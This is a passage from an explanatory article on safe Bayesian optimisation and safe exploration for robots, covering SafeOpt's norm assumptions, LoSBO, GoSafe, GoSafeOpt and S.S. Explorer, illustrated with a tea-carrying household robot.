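| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

With the correct norm, SafeOpt had no violations in a million runs. But in almost a third of those runs, the bounds were so wide that it never certified anything to explore, and doubling the norm raised that share to more than two thirds. In the row for 2.5, the average violation rate is below the 1% limit set by delta. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, though, and on the worst one, 1,338 of 10,000 runs contained a violation.

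A user therefore has to choose a value within a fairly narrow range without knowing where that range lies. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, consider it currently impossible to derive a reliable limit on the norm from what engineers usually know. Entering a very large number to be safe doesn't solve this, because nobody can say what counts as large. Researchers still assume a known limit on the norm, for example in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

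The robot can't calculate the norm from its own data alone. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that the simplest function through a finite set of readings never has a larger norm than the true function, and usually has a smaller one. The true function may dip sharply between two readings, where the robot has no data. Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm by measuring a function on finer and finer grids, tracking how the norm of the simplest fit rises, and extrapolating to where it should level off. Their theory supports this for functions that are somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. But the method needs noise-free readings and unrestricted access to the function, so it suits a simulator much better than a robot that is still learning which settings are safe.

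In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm while the robot explores. In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the trials so far, apart from noise. It calculates the norm of each function, discards a limited number of the largest norms, and sets B to the largest one left. A neural network makes a separate estimate, which can raise B but not lower it. With few trials, the functions differ widely and B is high. As data accumulate, the functions become more alike and B falls towards the true norm.

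Tokmak and colleagues also calculate norms for small regions around the trials, since a function is often roughest where it is unsafe. Their example is a machine that multiplies its error by a fixed number at each step. The error slowly dies away if that number is 0.9999 but grows without limit if it is 1.0001. A norm that covers both cases has to be huge, even if the robot stays far from the border between them. Using smaller regions lets the algorithm explore less conservatively where the function is smooth.

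The algorithm tuned two settings of a controller that balanced a real pendulum upright with a motor. It clearly improved the controller in 30 trials without breaking the safety limit. It also stayed safe in simulations with up to eight settings. SafeOpt often failed in these simulations when its norm was set too low, for example by crashing a lunar lander.

The formal guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. At the levels that Tokmak and colleagues chose, the guaranteed probability of a run without violations is about 89%, and there is a 1% chance that this guarantee fails because of an unlucky draw of random functions. It also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same source as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues admit that nobody has access to the process that generates true functions in nature. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, their estimate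 was too low only twice, but they had built those functions from random sums of bumps, just like the random functions behind the estimate. A user with one robot and one true function cannot check the assumption.

Another repair changes how R, the limit on measurement errors, is set. The usual formulas assume that very large errors are extremely rare and that the spread of errors is the same at every setting. Radar and lidar sensors can violate the first assumption. The tea robot could violate the second, because its camera image blurs more at higher speeds. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) replaces R with a limit taken from simulated errors. The user supplies any noise model from which a computer can draw samples. Before each update, the algorithm draws a batch of errors and uses the largest as its limit. A theorem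 gives the batch size needed. For the limit to cover a real error with 90% probability, the algorithm needs 71 draws in the first round and 171 in the 200th, at the levels used in the experiments and with one measured quantity.

In one simulated example, the noise grew with the setting and occasionally produced very large errors. The standard bounds led to a violation, but the new ones did not. The comparison rather favored the new method, because Tokmak and colleagues had set the standard version's R far below most of the errors in the example. They also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation.

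Users can check at least part of a noise model by running the robot at its safe seed a few hundred times and comparing the spread of the readings with the model, although they learn little this way about the noise at speeds they have not tried. They still cannot check the norm. Tokmak and colleagues assume that it is known and set it to 1 in every experiment. That was correct for the functions they had built to have a norm of 1, but it was another guess for the robot arm.

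### Repairs that do without the norm

Fiedler and colleagues' preferred repair removes the norm from the safety calculation. They call it LoSBO, for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After a reading y at setting x, it certifies every setting x′ for which:

y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

The proof is that the true value at x is at least y − E and can fall by at most L × d(x, x′) between x and x′. The tea calculations above follow this rule, with E equal to 2 millimetres. If L and E are right, no run violates the safety limit, so the guarantee needs no delta. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to try next, but a bad beta can only make the search less efficient.

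On the 100 functions with a norm of 10, LoSBO never broke the safety limit and failed to begin exploring in only 0.018% of runs. Its final performance was 90.9%, higher than that of any SafeOpt version in the table, which shows that the simpler safety rule need not make the search worse. The lack of violations is uninformative because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions, and the proof rules out violations when L is correct. They have not proved that LoSBO always finds the best setting it could safely reach, and they suspect that it fails to in some unusual cases.

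They also recommend doubling E in some applications, to prevent false alarms. At the highest speed the tea robot can certify, the true margin might be exactly 5 millimetres and the camera might read 3. The robot would then make an emergency stop although no violation had occurred. If the allowance is doubled from 2 millimetres to 4, every certified speed gives a reading of at least 5. However, the robot then stops speeding up when the reading reaches 9 millimetres, at a little over 0.41 metres per second. With the smaller allowance, it could have reached 0.44.

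In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues used the method to tune a steering controller on a real vehicle. The tuning improved the controller and kept to the safety constraints throughout.

LoSBO's assumptions are the easiest of these to argue about because they have physical units. An engineer can ask whether a margin could really shrink by more than 100 millimetres for each additional metre per second, and look for an answer in the physics of sloshing or a detailed simulation, the two sources Fiedler and colleagues suggest. Two accurate readings can be enough to show that this limit, called a Lipschitz constant, is too low, but no number of readings can confirm that it is high enough. Tokmak and colleagues consider Lipschitz constants about as hard to estimate as norms. A simulation helps only if it includes whatever makes the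 real margin drop. If it leaves out the rhythm of the robot's steps, it will miss the speeds at which the tea starts to slosh in time with them, where the margin could shrink much faster than the engineer assumed.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent fix, which also does not need a Lipschitz constant. The user supplies a set of basic shapes and a rule for drawing their weights at random, which together generate functions that should resemble the true one. The algorithm generates many such functions, adjusts each to fit the trials so far, and takes the highest and lowest values at each setting as its bounds. It certifies a setting if the lower bound is above the threshold. The shapes can include sudden jumps, which an ordinary smooth kernel would rule out.

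The number of functions needed depends on how many of them touch the edge of the resulting band. In an example with 1,000 settings, the older theory required 21,338 functions. Tokmak and colleagues found that 674 were enough, because only 28 determined the bounds. They then tuned two settings of a real balancing pendulum in 20 trials. In every trial, the motor's arm stayed within its limit of 90 degrees from its central position, and the pendulum stayed within its limit of 45 degrees from upright.

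The guarantee in this experiment is 90% for each trial, whereas SafeOpt's delta applies to a whole run. If each trial carried an independent 10% risk, all 20 would be safe only about 12% of the time. The pendulum run succeeded, but one run cannot show how much safer the method is than its guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on the true function being typical of those the user's recipe generates. This condition is easier to examine than a norm because people can look at the curves. For the tea, an engineer could generate a few hundred random curves of margin against speed and compare them with measurements from different mugs in a test kitchen. The comparison might expose a bad recipe, but it could not show that the recipe covers an untested mug. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong recipe to future work.

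## GoSafe: testing unproven controllers with a backup ready

SafeOpt and its repaired versions decide whether a setting is safe before the robot tries it, then wait for the result. That makes sense for a pulse from an electrode, but a robot's trial can last several seconds. In that time, the robot can take many measurements and stop partway if something starts to go wrong.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) builds an algorithm on this observation. The algorithm may try a setting that nobody has certified, as long as the robot stays in states from which a known controller can recover. A state is whatever determines how the robot will move next under a given controller, such as its position, tilt and speed. If the robot nears the edge of the recoverable states during a trial, a backup controller takes over.

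This lets a robot reach safe settings that SafeOpt can't reach because unsafe ones lie in between. Suppose the tea robot can vary how stiffly its arm holds the cup. A soft arm absorbs the jolt of each step and a stiff arm keeps the cup level, but at medium stiffness the arm and the tea sway together. If the safe seed is a soft setting, SafeOpt never gets past the medium ones. With GoSafe, the robot can try a stiff setting directly and return to the soft one if the cup begins to sway.

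### The three stages

Each pair in GoSafe's safe set combines a setting with a starting state. A run that uses that setting from that state should stay on the safe side of the threshold throughout. The safety function is the smallest margin during the run.

The first stage runs ordinary SafeOpt from one fixed starting state. It ends when further trials of certified settings would add little information about the best setting or the extent of the safe set.

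In the second stage, the algorithm also varies the starting state. It searches for more states from which a known setting can recover, not for better settings. It uses the same worst-case calculation as before, with a second Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the margin shrinks as the starting state changes. For example, the tea robot might start its soft hold with the cup tilted by one degree, then by two. This stage sometimes also connects safe settings that looked separate when every run began from the same state.

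The third stage tries uncertified settings. The algorithm picks the one its model is least certain about, starts from a state that has a known backup, and monitors the run. In each round, GoSafe runs the earliest unfinished stage. Baumann and colleagues put the risky stage last because a robot that can recover from only a few states would have to interrupt most of its trials.

### When the backup takes over

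GoSafe divides the possible states into a grid. A state is on the border of the safe set if the robot has a certified setting for it but not for at least one neighbouring state. When a trial of an uncertified setting reaches the border, the robot switches to a setting it has certified for that state.

The safety proof relies on a machine's state changing continuously. The robot can't leave the recoverable region without passing through its border, where it still has a working backup. Real sensors take readings at intervals, so a fast machine could cross the border between readings. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend switching to the backup slightly before the border, at a distance that depends on how fast the machine moves and how often it measures its state.

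If a trial finishes without an interruption, GoSafe adds its setting to the safe set and returns to the first stage to explore nearby settings. If the backup takes over, GoSafe puts the setting on a list of those not to repeat for now. An interruption shows only that the setting led to a state from which the robot had no certified way back, not that the setting was dangerous. As the robot learns to recover from more states, GoSafe rechecks the list and may retry a setting once the state where its trial stopped is no longer on the border.

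Baumann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − delta, no run in any of the three stages crosses the safety threshold. They make all the assumptions of SafeOpt's proof and also assume that the robot can monitor its state continuously.

A second theorem guarantees, with the same probability, that GoSafe eventually finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can reach. It can reach the best safe setting overall only if a run with that setting stays clear of the border of the largest recoverable region that the robot can learn without risk. If a safe setting leads through states outside that region, GoSafe interrupts it every time.

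This condition matters for the fast walking speeds at which the tea settles again, because speed is part of the robot's state. A robot that has only walked at 0.20 metres per second would reach the border soon after speeding up, even if the tea stayed calm. It would first have to learn, in the second stage, that it can slow down safely from 0.3 metres per second, then from 0.4, and so on. If the tea spills whenever the robot slows down through the middle speeds, GoSafe can't reach the fast speeds either. It can move between soft and stiff holds more easily, because a good hold of either kind keeps the cup in much the same states.

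### The pendulum that never fell

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a standard laboratory machine in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole hinged at its end. The algorithm tuned two gains, one applied to the pole's angle and one to the arm's. Both angles had to stay within 90 degrees of their central positions. The score rewarded small angles and counted the pole's angle four times as heavily as the arm's.

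The pendulum moves quickly, and the researchers read its state only 50 times a second, whereas 1,000 is typical in robotics. To allow for this, they handed control to the backup well before the pendulum reached either limit, 1.57 radians (90 degrees) from the centre. The backup took over when the lower confidence bound on the remaining margin fell below 1. The researchers fixed beta at 3, so the formal guarantee did not cover the experiment, and Fiedler and colleagues later showed that such fixed values can be unreliable.

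The first stage ran for 20 iterations and found the best controller that SafeOpt could have reached. The second stage ran for 100 iterations. In the third stage, most trials came too close to the border, and the backup took over to keep the pole balanced. Eventually one trial finished without interruption and revealed a second safe region. GoSafe explored this region with ordinary SafeOpt steps and found a controller slightly better than the best one in the first region. The researchers ran the whole procedure several times, and the pole never fell.

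Each interruption in the third stage was a deliberate near miss. The researchers entered it in the model as a trial with a score of 0 and a margin of 0, whatever angle the pole had reached. The zero margin is a placeholder, because the backup stopped the trial before anyone could see whether the pole would fall or steady itself with room to spare.

For comparison, Baumann and colleagues ran a method called expected improvement with constraints, or EIC, which avoids settings that look unsafe but allows failures. In two runs it found a similar optimum after 28 and 18 iterations, but 10 and 7 of those trials failed, more than a third in each run. GoSafe used 120 iterations before it tried its first uncertified setting. EIC was faster partly because the researchers set its kernel to treat results as changing more gradually, which allowed it to take larger steps.

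On this machine, GoSafe's caution required more than a hundred extra trials and prevented between seven and ten falls. The pendulum survived EIC's failures, but Baumann and colleagues point out that a more fragile robot would have suffered severe damage. Crossing the gap helped little here because the second region's best controller was only slightly better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a robot can cross a gap without failing than that doing so is worth the time.

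### GoSafeOpt: every safe run supplies backups

GoSafe's second stage becomes unmanageable for more complex machines because it explores a grid of states. A robot hand moving through space has three coordinates and three velocities, so a grid with 100 values for each would have a trillion states. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) consider more than three state variables too many for GoSafe.

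Their algorithm drops the second stage and gets its backups from runs the robot makes anyway. Suppose the soft hold has carried the tea safely across the kitchen, and at one point the cup was tilted three degrees and swinging to the left. If an untested setting later brings the robot into exactly that state, the soft hold will work from there, because it did before. How the robot got into the state makes no difference, since the future depends only on the present state and on what the robot does next. This is called the Markov property. Each reading in a safe run therefore adds a state with a known backup to the robot's records.

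A later trial will rarely pass through exactly the same state, so the robot has to judge whether it is close enough. It may continue with an untested setting as long as at least one recorded backup satisfies:

lower bound on the backup's margin ≥ L × (distance to the recorded state + Ξ)

L is a Lipschitz constant for changes of state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two readings. When no backup passes this test, the robot switches to the backup with the largest margin.

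In the tea example, let the cup's tilt stand in for the whole state. Suppose the soft hold has a certified margin of 12 millimetres above the threshold, each degree of difference in tilt reduces that margin by at most 2 millimetres, and the tilt can change by at most 1 degree between readings, which is Ξ. The robot may continue while its tilt is within 5 degrees of one that it recorded with the soft hold, because 2 × (5 + 1) = 12. If the next reading is 5.6 degrees away, the soft hold takes over. The previous reading was within 5 degrees, so the difference is now at most 6 degrees, which reduces the margin by at most 12 millimetres. Allowing for Ξ makes the robot switch one reading early, so the soft hold can still bring the cup back without crossing the threshold.

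If Ξ is too small, the robot may switch too late. Sukhija and colleagues admit that Ξ can be hard to estimate, and suggest estimating it from cautious experiments with the safe seed, from a simulator or from basic physics. Errors in measuring the state require an extra safety margin and add a small probability that the rule fails.

With these assumptions, Sukhija and colleagues prove the same kind of safety guarantee as for GoSafe. They also prove that the algorithm gets close to the best safe setting if that setting is discoverable. A setting is discoverable if ordinary SafeOpt steps could reach it from the safe set, including any settings that an uncertified trial has added. They argue that the best safe setting is often discoverable because good settings tend to take the robot through similar states.

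Both proofs cover only limits that apply at each moment, such as a distance from a wall, and not limits on a total, such as the heat a motor may build up during a run. The untested setting might use most of the allowance, and the backup might then use more than what remains, so the whole run exceeds the limit although each part looked safe on its own. SOOPER, the algorithm with the race car, handles this by keeping a running total.

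### What the robot arm showed

Sukhija and colleagues first used a simulated arm that had to reach a target and whose controller had two settings to tune. They mapped the safe settings by brute force, which they could do only in simulation, and found two separate regions. In 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started and hardly improved on its initial controller. GoSafeOpt found the other region, and its best controller scored almost exactly as high as the best one on the map.

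On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, or about four violations in 4,000 trials. All the violations occurred during ordinary SafeOpt steps rather than uncertified trials. GoSafeOpt monitors only the uncertified trials, so no backup was ready when a certificate turned out to be wrong. A household robot should probably keep its backup ready during certified trials too, even if this causes some needless interruptions.

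In a second simulated task, the arm had to follow a path and the algorithm tuned four settings. GoSafeOpt had no violations in 20 runs. EIC reached a similar score but averaged more than fifteen unsafe trials.

The hardware test used a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm that had to follow a path close to a wall. The algorithm tuned the arm's stiffness in three directions, between zero and 1.2 times the manufacturer's standard values, starting at 0.6 for all three. The arm measured its state 250 times a second and checked 100 times a second whether to switch to the backup. When an untested setting steered the arm too close to the wall, the backup turned it away.

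With GoSafeOpt, the arm never violated its safety limit in three runs of 50 trials. It also stayed within the limit with the version of SafeOpt used for comparison, but GoSafeOpt found a considerably better controller. That controller used the highest stiffness allowed, 1.2, in two directions, and the arm followed the path more accurately than with the manufacturer's settings. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that this task had separate safe regions, so SafeOpt might eventually have found the same controller. A backup can therefore also save time when the safe controllers all lie in one connected region.

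The robot still has to collect enough backups before it tries uncertified controllers. In a small simulation with two safe regions, GoSafeOpt found the better region sooner when it switched to uncertified trials after five ordinary steps than when it waited for ten. When it took only one ordinary step at a time, it had collected too few recoverable states and got stuck with a poor controller.

The engineers also had a good simulator, which they used to choose likely ranges for the kernel, beta and the distances in the switching rule. They then adjusted most of these figures through careful trials on the real arm. Sukhija and colleagues say the assumptions are hard to verify in practice. A robot in a home would need similar figures for each kind of task, and it would meet objects that nobody had put in the simulator.

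SOOPER applies the same idea to neural-network controllers. Wendl and colleagues train the new controller mostly inside a learned model of the world. A run in that model ends where the backup would take over in reality, and the controller receives a cautious estimate of what the backup would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid interruptions when it can do better than the backup. In one simulated task, the controller worked from camera images alone. SOOPER needs a complete cautious controller as its backup before learning starts, whereas GoSafeOpt can begin with one safe setting and collect more backups as it goes.

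### Which household actions can a robot take back?

A backup helps if danger builds gradually, the robot can measure it, and a safe state is still reachable. Carrying a cup often meets these conditions. So does closing a stiff drawer, because the robot can feel the force rise and let go before something inside breaks. A robot wiping a shelf could slow down and withdraw its arm as the cloth nears a vase.

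Stopping abruptly is often the wrong backup, because a robot carrying a full cup may spill the tea. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot that abandons a task while carrying a filled container must still steady the container or put it down. The right backup for the tea robot is to slow down gently, which requires enough clear floor ahead of it.

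No backup can help once the robot has let go of a glass over a hard floor, because the controller can still move the arm but can't affect the glass. A backup can prevent some spills when the robot is pouring. Water in a cup does no harm while the level is below the rim, so the robot can watch the level and stop early, allowing for the water still in the air. But if hot water has landed on someone's hand, tilting the kettle back only limits the injury. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, gives a laboratory example in which a cap slips while a robot is unscrewing it from a vial, and moving the arm back to its earlier position does not put the cap back as it was.

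A robot can sometimes use a reversible action to test whether an irreversible one is safe. *LEAF* (2026), a study of whether robots run by AI agents notice and fix their own failures, includes written instructions for such robots to make a small, reversible test before releasing an object, pushing it quickly or moving it towards an edge. Before letting go of a glass, for example, the robot could lower it until the shelf takes the weight, loosen its grip slightly, and check whether the glass shifts while its fingers are still around it. A shift would warn the robot before the glass falls. Such a test does not help if the glass has a hidden crack or if the action cannot be tried gently first.

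Some trials are harmless but cannot be undone, such as cracking an egg into a bowl. GoSafe and GoSafeOpt do not cover these trials because they assume that the robot can begin again from a suitable starting state. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) address this problem in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*. Their algorithm learns the probability that a run stays safe and the probability that it ends somewhere from which the system can return to its starting conditions. It selects only trials for which cautious estimates of both are high enough. They give the example of chemical reactors, which operators can often reset only early on, before irreversible reactions occur. So far they have tested the method only on a simulated two-dimensional system.

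If the robot can no longer prevent a failure, it can still try to reduce the damage. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) introduces a simulator for studying what happens when household robots spill, drop things or fall. For example, a robot that is about to lose its grip on a cup might swing it away from a laptop. Reducing damage is useful, but it is not safe exploration, because the violation still happens.

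The hardest cases are those in which the robot's description of its state leaves something out. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. If the robot monitors only the distance between its arm and the pitcher, that distance can look safe until the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. The switching rule would then never trigger a backup. If something else did trigger one, the robot would be relying on earlier runs with lamps whose cords were free.

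A bystander causes the same difficulty. Suppose the robot learned its backup in an empty kitchen, where it takes two seconds to slow down while carrying a pan of hot oil. If the robot takes 250 readings a second, a child running at 3 metres per second moves only about a centimetre between readings, so the robot can detect the child almost at once. But the child can run 6 metres in the two seconds the backup needs, and the earlier runs contain no information about where the child will go.

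## Pushing unknown containers without tipping them over

A backup controller can rescue a trial only if the robot has measured its situation correctly, but on a pantry shelf the robot can't see everything it needs to measure. To reach the rice at the back, it may have to push past jars that look the same, although one is full of flour and the next is nearly empty. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for this kind of task, called S.S. Explorer. The robot has to move its hand across a table of containers without tilting any of them beyond a set angle, and it doesn't know their weight, balance or friction. It can learn how a container reacts only by touching it, and a careless touch could knock the container over.

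### Why tilt gives an early warning

A pushed container slides or starts to tip, depending on which takes less force. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies*, compare the two forces when choosing where a robot should push. For a slow push straight towards the edge over which the container would tip, they are:

force to slide = friction coefficient × weight

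force to tip = weight × (horizontal distance from the centre of mass to that edge ÷ height of the push)

The weight appears in both lines and cancels out, so a heavy jar is as likely to tip as a light one with the same base and friction. In the simulated pantry that Shinde and colleagues used, each container had a radius of 5 centimetres and the robot pushed at a height of 15 centimetres. A container with its centre of mass above the middle of its base would then tip before it slides if the friction coefficient is above 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. If the robot pushed at a height of 5 centimetres, the coefficient would have to be above 1.

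A container that has started to tip will still drop back onto its base if the robot withdraws, until its centre of mass passes over the edge it is balancing on. For these containers, that happens at the angle given by:

tan(toppling angle) = 5 cm ÷ height of the centre of mass

The containers were 20 centimetres tall. One with its centre of mass halfway up topples at about 27 degrees, and one with its centre of mass 15 centimetres up topples at about 18. Shinde and colleagues set their limit at 18 degrees, which leaves a wide margin for most containers but almost none for a top-heavy one. The tilt grows gradually as the robot pushes, until the container reaches its toppling angle, so the robot has time to back off.

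The pushing force gives a second warning, because it falls as the container nears its toppling angle and reaches zero there. *Before the Tipping Point* (Hyland, Xiao and Onal, 2026) uses this to estimate an unknown object's toppling angle from one push that stops before the object topples. The robot tips the object slowly, withdraws when the force has dropped to a chosen fraction of its peak, and calculates the rest of the force curve. For a plastic box that topples at 17.5 degrees, a push that stopped at a tenth of the peak force gave an estimate of 17.6 degrees. That push tilted the box to about 16 degrees, according to the formula for the force. Stopping at half the peak would keep the tilt to about 9 degrees, but the estimates generally get worse the earlier the robot stops. When it stopped while the force was still above 65% of its peak, there was too little data for a reliable estimate.

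A torch with a round base swivelled when the robot tipped it, so the robot got no valid estimate of its physical properties. Pantry jars have round bases too. In *Multi-Modal Non-Prehensile Estimation of Physical Parameters via Press-and-Pull Tipping* (2026), Hyland, Xiao and Onal hold the base in place by having the robot's finger press down on top of the object while pulling it. They also have the robot push the object low down to make it slide, because tipping does not measure friction and sliding alone cannot separate friction from weight. With measurements like these, a robot could set a separate tilt limit for each container, whereas S.S. Explorer applies one limit to all of them.

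The drawback of using tilt as the safety function is that it stays at zero until the robot touches the container. A Gaussian process is suited to functions that change gradually, so it would model this badly. Shinde and colleagues add a closeness score to the tilt, which rises to 5 as the robot's hand reaches the container. Touching an upright container scores 5, and tilting it by 18 degrees scores 23, which is the safety threshold. Higher values mean more danger here, so the robot has to keep the upper confidence bound below the threshold.

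### Keeping a way back

S.S. Explorer builds on two earlier algorithms for robots that explore unknown ground. SafeOpt can switch from one setting directly to any other, but a moving robot has to pass through the places in between and can get trapped. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced SafeMDP to prevent this. SafeMDP adds a place to the safe set only if the place is safe and the robot can reach it and return by safe routes.

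The researchers tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using height maps of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety threshold at a cautious 25 degrees. Only climbing counted as dangerous, so the rover could drive down into a crater without a violation and then find every way out too steep. SafeMDP kept the rover out of the crater and explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version without the return condition soon got stuck in a place with no safe path to its next target. As with the quadrotor, the researchers fixed beta at 2.

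In a pantry, the equivalent of the crater might be a gap between two jars that the robot's hand can enter but can't leave without tipping one of them.

SafeMDP maps everything it can safely reach, which is wasteful if the robot only has to fetch the rice. GoOSE, which Turchetta and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns only about places that matter for a goal. It keeps a pessimistic safe set, which the robot may enter, and an optimistic one, which also includes places that could still turn out to be safe. GoOSE plans a route to the goal through the optimistic set, then takes measurements inside the pessimistic set that could show that the next part of the route is safe. In 64 simulated Mars scenarios, it needed on average 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe route.

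### When a push can end in several ways

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that the robot always reaches its intended position. This is a poor assumption for a robot pushing jars, because the same push may slide one jar straight ahead and make another turn. S.S. Explorer treats the result of each action as random and checks the full range of likely results before the robot moves.

In the simplest version, the robot moves on a grid and has a list of the squares where each action might take it. It may take an action only if every square on that action's list is safe and has a way back to the robot's earlier safe set. This requires each square to have an action that might bring the robot closer to that set and cannot take it out of the safe squares. The algorithm removes squares that fail this test and repeats the test on the rest until none fail. The robot may need many attempts to get back from the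 remaining squares, but it will eventually succeed with probability 1.

Shinde and colleagues tried this on eight simulated maps with hazards such as craters. The robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise veered to one side. S.S. Explorer reached the goal in all 80 trials without breaking the safety limit. GoOSE, which they had adapted to check its next step and replan, reached the goal in 35% of trials and broke the safety limit in the other 65%.

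A robot hand moves too finely for a coarse grid, so a second version describes the result of each move with a bell curve. Suppose the model predicts that a move will tilt a jar by 10 degrees, with an uncertainty of 2 degrees, and beta is 2. If the hand lands exactly where the robot intends, the upper bound is 14 degrees, and the move passes the 18-degree limit. Now suppose the hand typically lands 1 centimetre off, and each centimetre changes the tilt by 4 degrees. The two sources of uncertainty combine:

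√(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5 degrees

10 + 2 × 4.5 = 19 degrees

The robot now rejects the move. This check covers only the likely landing points, because a bell curve gives every point some probability.

The tilt could also peak partway through a move and fall again before the move ends. To allow for this, the planner lowers the threshold by the most that the tilt could rise in half a step. With steps of 1 centimetre and a Lipschitz constant of 4 degrees per centimetre, the planning threshold would drop from 18 degrees to 16.

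The version for continuous movement doesn't guarantee that the robot has a way back. Shinde and colleagues dropped that condition to keep the calculation manageable, so the robot may stay within its limit and still get stuck.

### A separate model for each jar

If a robot records where its hand was relative to a jar when the jar tilted, it can still use the record after the jar moves. It couldn't if it had recorded only that the jar tilted by 6 degrees when its hand was 40 centimetres from the wall. Shinde, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proposed such object-centred coordinates in *Object-centric Representations for Interactive Online Learning with Non-Parametric Methods*, and S.S. Explorer uses them. They work only if the surface is the same everywhere, because a jar that slides easily in one place may catch on a sticky patch in another and tip.

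Each jar gets its own Gaussian process, because jars that look alike may react differently. The robot may move its hand only to positions that are safe for every jar, so the overall safe set is the intersection of the individual ones. If the upper bound on tilt at a position is 8 degrees for one jar and 20 degrees for its neighbour, the robot avoids that position.

The intersection of the jars' safe sets can shrink as the jars move. Suppose the robot's hand passes between two jars and nudges one into the gap behind the hand. That jar now blocks the way back, and the robot may not be able to push it safely. Even if each jar's safe set includes a way back, the intersection may not. Shinde and colleagues list this loss of the return guarantee as one of their method's limitations. A robot that gets stuck can hold still and wait for someone to free its hand, which is safer than forcing its way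 out.

The models also slow down as data accumulate. The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, so doubling the readings makes the computation take about eight times as long.

### Simulated containers and real crisp cans

For the pantry test, Shinde and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to reach the far side of a table through one or two rows of containers. The containers looked identical but weighed between 0.25 and 5 kilograms and had different centres of mass. The researchers restricted the arm's movements so that it could not go around the containers. They ran 55 trials over 11 arrangements and compared S.S. Explorer with a version of GoOSE that used the same object-centred models but ignored randomness.

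S.S. Explorer assumes that the hand's landing point is uncertain, rather than predicting how a container will move. Someone has to choose the amount of uncertainty, and Shinde and colleagues tried standard deviations of about 1.3 and 1.4 centimetres, both larger than the arm's 1-centimetre steps.

| Method | Reached the goal safely | Broke the tilt limit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE with object-centred models | 20 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 7 of 55 |
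| S.S. Explorer, 1.3 cm | 45 of 55 | 2 of 55 | 8 of 55 |
| S.S. Explorer, 1.4 cm | 42 of 55 | 0 of 55 | 13 of 55 |

Taking randomness into account clearly helped. The two versions of S.S. Explorer differed as expected, with more caution leading to fewer violations and fewer completed tasks, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers then tested a real arm holding a spatula. It had to cross a table of Pringles cans filled with different layers of rocks and packing foam. The arm kept every can within the limit, both in an easy arrangement and in a harder one with the cans closer together. A robot that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over. This comparison was easier to win than the one in simulation because the straight-line robot made no attempt to be safe, and the test covered only two arrangements. A camera measured each can's tilt using printed markers,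 which jars in a home do not have.

### When jars push each other

S.S. Explorer does not model contact between containers. If the robot gently pushes one jar into another, the second may tip without the robot touching it. The second jar's model bases its predictions only on the position of the robot's hand relative to that jar, so it does not account for this risk. If the second jar tilts without falling, the robot attributes the tilt to the position of its own hand and may draw the wrong conclusion. Shinde and colleagues say they could add the positions of nearby objects to each model, but this would further slow calculations that are already slow. This may be the method's most serious weakness on a full shelf, where jars touch each other.

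In *Learning to Nudge*, some of the same researchers (Jin, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated arm push four bottles around, including into each other, and trained a neural network on the safe and unsafe results. The network receives the recent movements of one bottle and a proposed position for the robot's hand, and estimates whether the move is safe for that bottle. It can pick up signs of hidden contact. For example, a bottle that drifts left when the robot pushes it forward is probably pressing against something. The robot runs the network for each bottle and judges the move by the worst result. If the move fails, the robot looks for the most similar one that passes.

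Jin and colleagues tested the network on tables with up to 40 bottles, with a tilt limit of 15 degrees and 100 trials for each number of bottles. The more cautious of two versions never exceeded the limit with 4 or 10 bottles. It did in some trials with 20 and 40, but in those trials the largest tilt averaged 17.7 and 18.9 degrees. A bottle of that shape tilted that far would still drop back onto its base if its centre of mass were halfway up. When the arm simply headed for its target, the largest tilt in trials that exceeded the limit averaged between 46 and 68 degrees.

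This method's unsafe pushes all happen in the simulator rather than on real bottles, so its safety depends on how well the simulator matches a real shelf. The simulated bottles were all the same size and weighed between 1.3 and 2 kilograms, and Jin and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a physical robot. S.S. Explorer, by contrast, learns about the real jars in front of it.

### Who may lower beta when the robot is stuck?

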